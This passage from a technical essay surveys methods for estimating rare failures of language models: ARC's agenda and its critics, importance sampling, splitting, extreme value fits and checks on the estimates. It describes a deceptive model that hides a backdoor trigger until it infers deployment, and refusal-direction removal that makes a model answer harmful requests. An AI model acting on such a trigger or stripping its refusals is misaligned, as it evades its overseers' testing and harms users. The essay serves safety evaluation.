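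Researchers at the center usually reply that they only need to know the probability as well as the model does. Matolcsi worked there for more than a year and writes that he still can't explain what this means. He argues that if the model's knowledge is an explicit belief that a scheming model uses in its planning, the task is to extract that belief, and calculating distributions of activations doesn't help. If the knowledge is more implicit in the weights, he doesn't know how to define it. The 3-SAT example gives the idea a clearer meaning when a known process selected the formula, but nobody has shown how to apply the idea to a trained language model.

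His strongest example is a trigger that testers can't produce. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody knows. A deceptive model could behave well until it saw those factors, from which it would infer that it was running in the future. A random number of the right length has about a 10⁻³⁰⁸ chance of being one of them. Even a perfect estimate of the failure's probability would be so small that training to reduce it would probably not change the model's plan.

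Neyman and colleagues respond that developers should be able to specify distributions they can't sample from. For instance, a developer could describe an input as "the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors, and then estimate how the model would behave. This would help with triggers that somebody had thought of, but with others only if the search for bad distributions found them.

To handle correlations in the inputs, the Alignment Research Center now proposes learning about the data from samples but analysing the model only by calculation. It reasons that training may have shaped the model to fool its developers, whereas nobody has optimised the outside world to do so. In the example of untrue, unnecessary and unkind prompts, developers could measure how often the three properties occur together. But if they occur together very rarely, developers would need either an enormous number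 of prompts or another assumption about the tail.

Matolcsi also objects in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that dividing a limited budget among the facts an explanation could cover is crucial, and that nobody knows how to do it. A poor division could leave out the "lethality" feature.

Matolcsi is more hopeful about using such estimates as a training signal. Even an inaccurate estimate could be useful if lowering it made the model safer. He also thinks experiments with much simpler tools would be worthwhile.

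Paul Christiano, who returned as the center's executive director in 2026, also considers success unlikely. He writes in *Returning to ARC* that the plan depends on two bets. He thinks the first, that everything a network does has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives the second, that finding these explanations is practical, less than a 50% chance. He gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that the center will find out within 6 to 12 months.

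## Methods that work in the tail directly, and how to check a truncated estimate

The explanations that the Alignment Research Center hopes for don't yet exist for any trained language model. Other researchers estimate rare failures with importance sampling, multilevel splitting or extreme value extrapolation. These methods produce failures or near misses and then work back to the original probability. They don't need to drop higher cumulants, but each relies on a different assumption about behaviour that nobody has sampled.

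### Sampling from a less safe copy

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular request. They sample answers from a less safe copy of the model, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

Making the copy takes no training. The difference between the model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones gives a "refusal direction". Removing part of this direction from the activations while the model writes makes it less likely to refuse. Removing more produces more harmful answers but also makes the copy less like the original, so the importance weights vary more.

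Variation in the weights reduces the effective sample size. If the logarithm of the weight is Gaussian with variance v, then N weighted samples give only about as much precision as N/eᵛ ordinary ones. The weight is a product of one ratio per token, so v grows with the length of the answer. If each token adds 0.05 to v, the effective sample size falls by a factor of 2.7 after 20 tokens and 22,000 after 200.

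Angell and colleagues limit this loss in two ways. The copy can write just the first few tokens before the original model takes over, and at each token they can mix the copy's probabilities with the original's. Mixing also ensures that the mixture can produce every answer the original can, which importance sampling requires. But the importance weights for long answers can still be very large, up to 10¹⁰⁰ if the original contributes a tenth of the mixture at each of 100 tokens.

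Estimates from 1,000 samples generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 on the five models and 313 requests in the repeated-sampling test. Across all the tests, which also covered flattery and made-up facts, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. It could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples.

The comparison leaves out requests for which the direct count was zero, so it can't confirm much smaller estimates. The method estimated a 5 × 10⁻¹² chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. For a paraphrase of the same request, the estimate was 1.5 × 10⁻³, or 300 million times higher. Even if the first estimate is right, it is a poor guide to how the model handles such requests in general.

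Dorman and colleagues apply exponential tilting to whole answers instead of altering the model. They estimated how often a small model that writes children's stories produced unusually hard-to-read ones. Their sampler repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result so that hard-to-read stories become common.

Concentrating samples where failures cluster also helps with ordinary mistakes. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports relative standard errors of about 1% for models that fail on 0.01% to 0.1% of questions. For one of these models, with an estimated failure rate of 0.0254%, plain sampling would need about 39 million runs to be as accurate.

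### Thirty times fewer rollouts

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri use a series of models between the safe one and the unsafe one. (A rollout is one sampled answer.) Their original model was Qwen 3 4B, and the unsafe version had its refusal direction removed. They computed both models' logits at every token and sampled from the blend

α × (original logits) + (1 − α) × (unsafe logits).

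Setting α = 1 gives the original model. In experiments, the logarithm of the rate at which the model complied with a harmful request was roughly linear in α once the rate was below about 50%. If the model complies 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, extending the line to α = 1 gives an estimate of one in 100,000.

They tested the method on harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100, to see whether it could predict which ones the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 rollouts. The method needed up to 30 times fewer rollouts than direct sampling to separate these requests from the rest equally well. This test measures only ranking, so the score would be the same if every estimate were 50 times too low. The method also beat importance sampling, but that baseline sampled directly from the unsafe model, without the mixing and tuning that Angell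 and colleagues used.

The straight line is in effect another truncation. Suppose the blend reweighted whole answers instead of single tokens, and let R be the logarithm of an answer's probability under the unsafe model divided by its probability under the original. The logarithm of the compliance rate would then be

ln p + K_c(1 − α) − K(1 − α),

where p is the original model's compliance rate, K is the cumulant generating function of R over all the original model's answers, and K_c is the same function over its compliant answers only. A straight line keeps only the means of R and assumes that the higher cumulants cancel. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the linear relation is an observation that may not hold elsewhere.

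### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, which Bouchet and colleagues used on atmospheric jets, needs a score s that measures how close a run came to failure. With rising thresholds L₁ to Lₘ, the last of which marks failure, the probability of failure is

P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ Lₘ, given s ≥ Lₘ₋₁).

If a failure has a probability of one in a billion and each threshold is set so that a tenth of the current samples pass it, nine thresholds are enough. Starting with 1,000 samples, the method keeps the best 100 at each stage and makes 900 new ones from them by small random changes, rejecting any that fall below the threshold. This takes 8,200 runs in total. If the samples at each stage were independent, each factor would have a relative error of about 9.5%, and the product would have one of about 28%. Plain sampling would need about 12 billion runs for the same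 accuracy.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) points out that the thresholds must be close enough together. If three thresholds each let through one sample in 1,000, about one of the 1,000 samples would survive each stage, and the estimate would be useless.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applies splitting to commercial models through their public interfaces. Its prompts are strings of about 40 tokens generated from random Gaussian vectors, and its "failure" is an extremely long answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. A tenth of the samples passed at each of the first three stages and 33.5% passed at the last, so the estimated probability of failure is 0.1³ × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10⁻⁴. The estimate took 3,700 runs. Plain sampling would have produced about one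 such answer in the same number of runs.

That probability applies only to these artificial prompts. Using a different small model to generate the prompts sometimes changed the estimate for the same target model by up to a factor of about 100. The provider's safety filter also blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude.

Splitting assumes that the sampler can reach every part of the region above each threshold. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) states the requirement as knowing how to sample from each conditional distribution in the product. Making small changes to existing survivors samples from these distributions only approximately.

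### Extreme value extrapolation

Extreme value theory extrapolates from the largest observations. For most standard continuous distributions, the amount by which X exceeds a high threshold u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

The scale β sets the units and the shape ξ determines the kind of tail. If ξ is positive, the tail falls as a power of y. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/β). If ξ is negative, the tail stops at y = −β/ξ.

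Small errors in ξ can change the estimate greatly. Suppose 100 of 10,000 samples exceed u, and the target is ten scale units above u. With ξ = 0, the estimated probability is 0.01 × e⁻¹⁰, or 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. But an estimate of ξ from 100 values is typically off by about 0.1. With ξ = 0.1 the estimated probability is 22 times higher, and with ξ = −0.1 it is zero.

Jones and colleagues assume that ξ is zero instead of estimating it. They score each query as −ln(−ln p), where p is the probability that the query produces a harmful response. They then fit a line to the ten highest scores, which gives the logarithm of the fraction of queries above each score.

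Across test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, the extreme value method's forecast of the worst query's probability was typically off by a factor of about 50, compared with about 240 for a Gaussian fitted to all the scores. With 1,000 test queries, the extreme value method's typical error fell to a factor of 16 to 29, depending on the size of the deployment.

The gap was larger for forecasts of how often a query's probability would exceed a fixed level, when such queries were too rare to show up in testing. The extreme value forecasts were typically off by a factor of 6 or 7, and the Gaussian ones by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. The Gaussian error was largest with the largest test sets, perhaps because events too rare to appear in those sets were further into the tail.

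Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation, as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues suggest using their importance sampling estimates instead. The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ.

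### A failure that no sample approaches

All three approaches can miss a failure that is unrelated to the ones they find. Suppose a model fails on ordinary requests with probability one in a billion, and its near misses on these requests become gradually rarer as they get closer to failure. Suppose also that one request in a million contains a trigger that always makes the model fail. The true probability of failure is then about one in a million.

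Suppose an importance sampler makes the ordinary failure happen half the time but draws the trigger only once in a billion samples. With 1,000 samples, the estimate will almost certainly be 10⁻⁹, with an apparent error of about 3%. One such run in a million will include a triggered request, whose weight of 1,000 raises the estimate to about 1. The estimates are right on average but almost always 1,000 times too low.

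With splitting, triggered requests should make up half of the population once only one ordinary request in a million passes the threshold. But the sampler makes new requests by slightly changing old ones, so it will probably never produce a triggered request if none of the survivors is close to one. Extreme value extrapolation will probably miss the trigger too, because 1,000 test queries have only a 0.1% chance of including it, and the highest ordinary scores contain no information about it.

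Drawing some of the samples from the original distribution partly fixes this. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, do so because an earlier method could miss isolated failure regions. If a tenth of the samples come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 10. They prove that their estimate converges to the true probability as the number of runs grows, but finding this trigger would still take about ten million runs.

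### Checking a truncated estimate

The simplest test of a truncated estimate is to raise K and see whether the estimate settles. It is a bad sign if the estimate jumps by orders of magnitude, alternates between high and low values, or becomes negative. But an estimate can settle on the wrong answer. In the earlier example of a Gaussian that jumps to 10 once in a billion draws, the Gram–Charlier estimates of the chance of reaching 10 are as follows.

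| Highest order K | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.62 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 3 | 7.62 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 4 | 7.65 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 5 | 8.2 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ |
| 8 | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| True value | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

The estimate appears to have settled to within half a percent by K = 4, the highest value Wu and colleagues used in their experiments.

Testing whether the moments are realisable, meaning that some distribution has them, requires no runs of the model. The moments fail if the moment matrix has a negative eigenvalue. Passing doesn't show that the tail is right, since every Gaussian passes. A truncation that fails can still be useful. The first four cumulants of the ten waiting times gave a fair saddlepoint estimate in the upper tail, even though no distribution has exactly four nonzero cumulants.

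Another check is to lower the threshold until sampling can measure the probability, then compare the estimate with the sampled value. For the ten waiting times, 100,000 samples would include about 100 totals more than four standard deviations above the mean. The Gaussian estimate is too low by a factor of 1.6 at two standard deviations, 5 at three and 32 at four. This steady growth is a clear sign that the estimate will be even further off at five standard deviations, where the factor is 450. Passing the check shows only that the estimate is right for events common enough to sample. For example, the Gaussian that jumps to 10 would pass at every threshold that 100,000 samples could test.

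Developers can also plant a failure of known probability. For instance, they could train a copy of the model to fail whenever two particular tokens appear, each with probability one in 30,000. After confirming that the trigger works, they would run the estimator on the original and on the copy. The estimate for the copy should be higher by about 10⁻⁹. If it barely changes, the estimator has failed the test. The table above amounts to such a test, and truncation at K = 4 fails it. Passing is evidence only that the estimator can detect failures similar to the planted one. A deliberately planted trigger may be easier to detect than one that ordinary training has spread across many layers.

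The last check is to tilt the inputs until the event is common, then compare the truncated estimate with sampling under the tilted inputs. If exponential tilting raises the mean waiting time from 1 to 2.58, the total that was five standard deviations above the mean becomes the new mean. The chance of exceeding that total is then 45.8%. A Gaussian gives 50%, and adding the skewness correction gives 45.8%. A large disagreement after tilting would mean that the truncation fails even for common events.

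Passing this check doesn't validate the original estimate. Without the tilt, the same skewness correction gives a probability 32 times too low. Passing only supports estimating under the tilted distribution and then undoing the tilt, as the saddlepoint method does. The check also covers only the failures that the tilt makes common, so a tilt towards one kind of failure can leave a separate trigger as rare as before.

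### Letting the truncation choose the samples

A truncated estimate that is too inaccurate to trust can still guide importance sampling. The method uses the truncation to choose where to sample, runs the real model to check whether each sample is a failure, and uses exact weights to correct for the choice of where to sample. Errors in the truncation increase the number of samples needed but don't bias the answer.

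For the ten waiting times, we can use the cumulants to choose the tilt. The table shows how many runs it takes to estimate the probability at five standard deviations to within 10%.

| Cumulants used to choose the tilt | Tilt s | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain sampling) | 0 | 770,000 |
| 2 | 1.58 | Impossible |
| 3 | 0.853 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 0.712 | 900 |
| All | 0.613 | 630 |

With two cumulants, the method gives a tilt above 1, which doesn't exist for exponential waiting times. With four cumulants, the saddlepoint estimate alone was 34% too low. Using the same four cumulants to guide sampling gives an unbiased estimate and takes less than 50% more runs than the best tilt.

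Engineers do something similar with fast approximations to slow simulations. *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability* (2021) describes a version that runs the approximation on many inputs, fits a distribution to the inputs predicted to fail, and runs the full simulation only on samples from that distribution.

The ideal sampling distribution is the original one restricted to failures. Every weight would then equal the failure probability P, and Renganathan and Booth point out that a single sample would give the exact answer. For any other sampling distribution, the variance of an estimate from M samples is

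(E[w · 1(failure)] − P²)/M,

where w is the weight, 1(failure) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the average is over the original distribution. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) notes that the variance of the weights determines how many samples a given accuracy requires.

This variance can make the hybrid useless. If X has an exponential tail and someone samples from a fitted Gaussian, the weights grow without limit in the tail and their variance is infinite. The variance also grows as outputs get longer, as with the less safe copies. A useful warning sign is a low effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², calculated over the sampled failures. If 1,000 failures have an effective sample size of 3, a handful of them largely determine the estimate. But a large effective sample size doesn't rule out a missed failure. In the trigger example,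 all the sampled failures have the same weight, so the effective sample size equals the number of sampled failures, which is its maximum.

The truncation can also serve as a control variate. Let f be 1 if the real model fails and 0 otherwise, and let g be a cheap approximation to f. Then

E[f] = E[g] + E[f − g].

Sampling has to estimate only the second term, which is small if g is accurate. Suppose P is one in a million and g misses 1% of the failures but never raises a false alarm. Estimating P to within 10% then takes about a million runs instead of 100 million. However, E[g] has to be exact, or estimated accurately from many runs that take little compute. If it comes from an uncorrected truncation, the final estimate contains the same error.

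*Control Variates for Stochastic Simulation of Chemical Reaction Networks* (Backenköhler, Bortolussi and Wolf, 2019) avoids that problem by using the exact moment equations without closing them. In the pair-destruction system, for example, the long-run average of n² − n − k/2 is exactly zero, so any nonzero average in a simulation is sampling error and can be used to correct other averages. With k = 200, this correction would remove about 96% of the variance for the estimated mean, but only about 0.002% for the estimated chance of an empty container.

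Another hybrid method runs the real model only on inputs that the approximation places near the boundary between success and failure. *Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement* (2015) uses the real model there because a small error in the approximation can move many inputs across the boundary, so sampling the approximation alone can give wrong failure probabilities however accurate it is. *Determination of Bond Wire Failure Probabilities in Microelectronic Packages* (2016) applies this method to the tiny wires inside chip packages, checking the inputs closest to the boundary in batches until the estimate stops changing. If a neural network has a hidden trigger, the approximation could be badly wrong about inputs it places far from the boundary, and this method would never check them.
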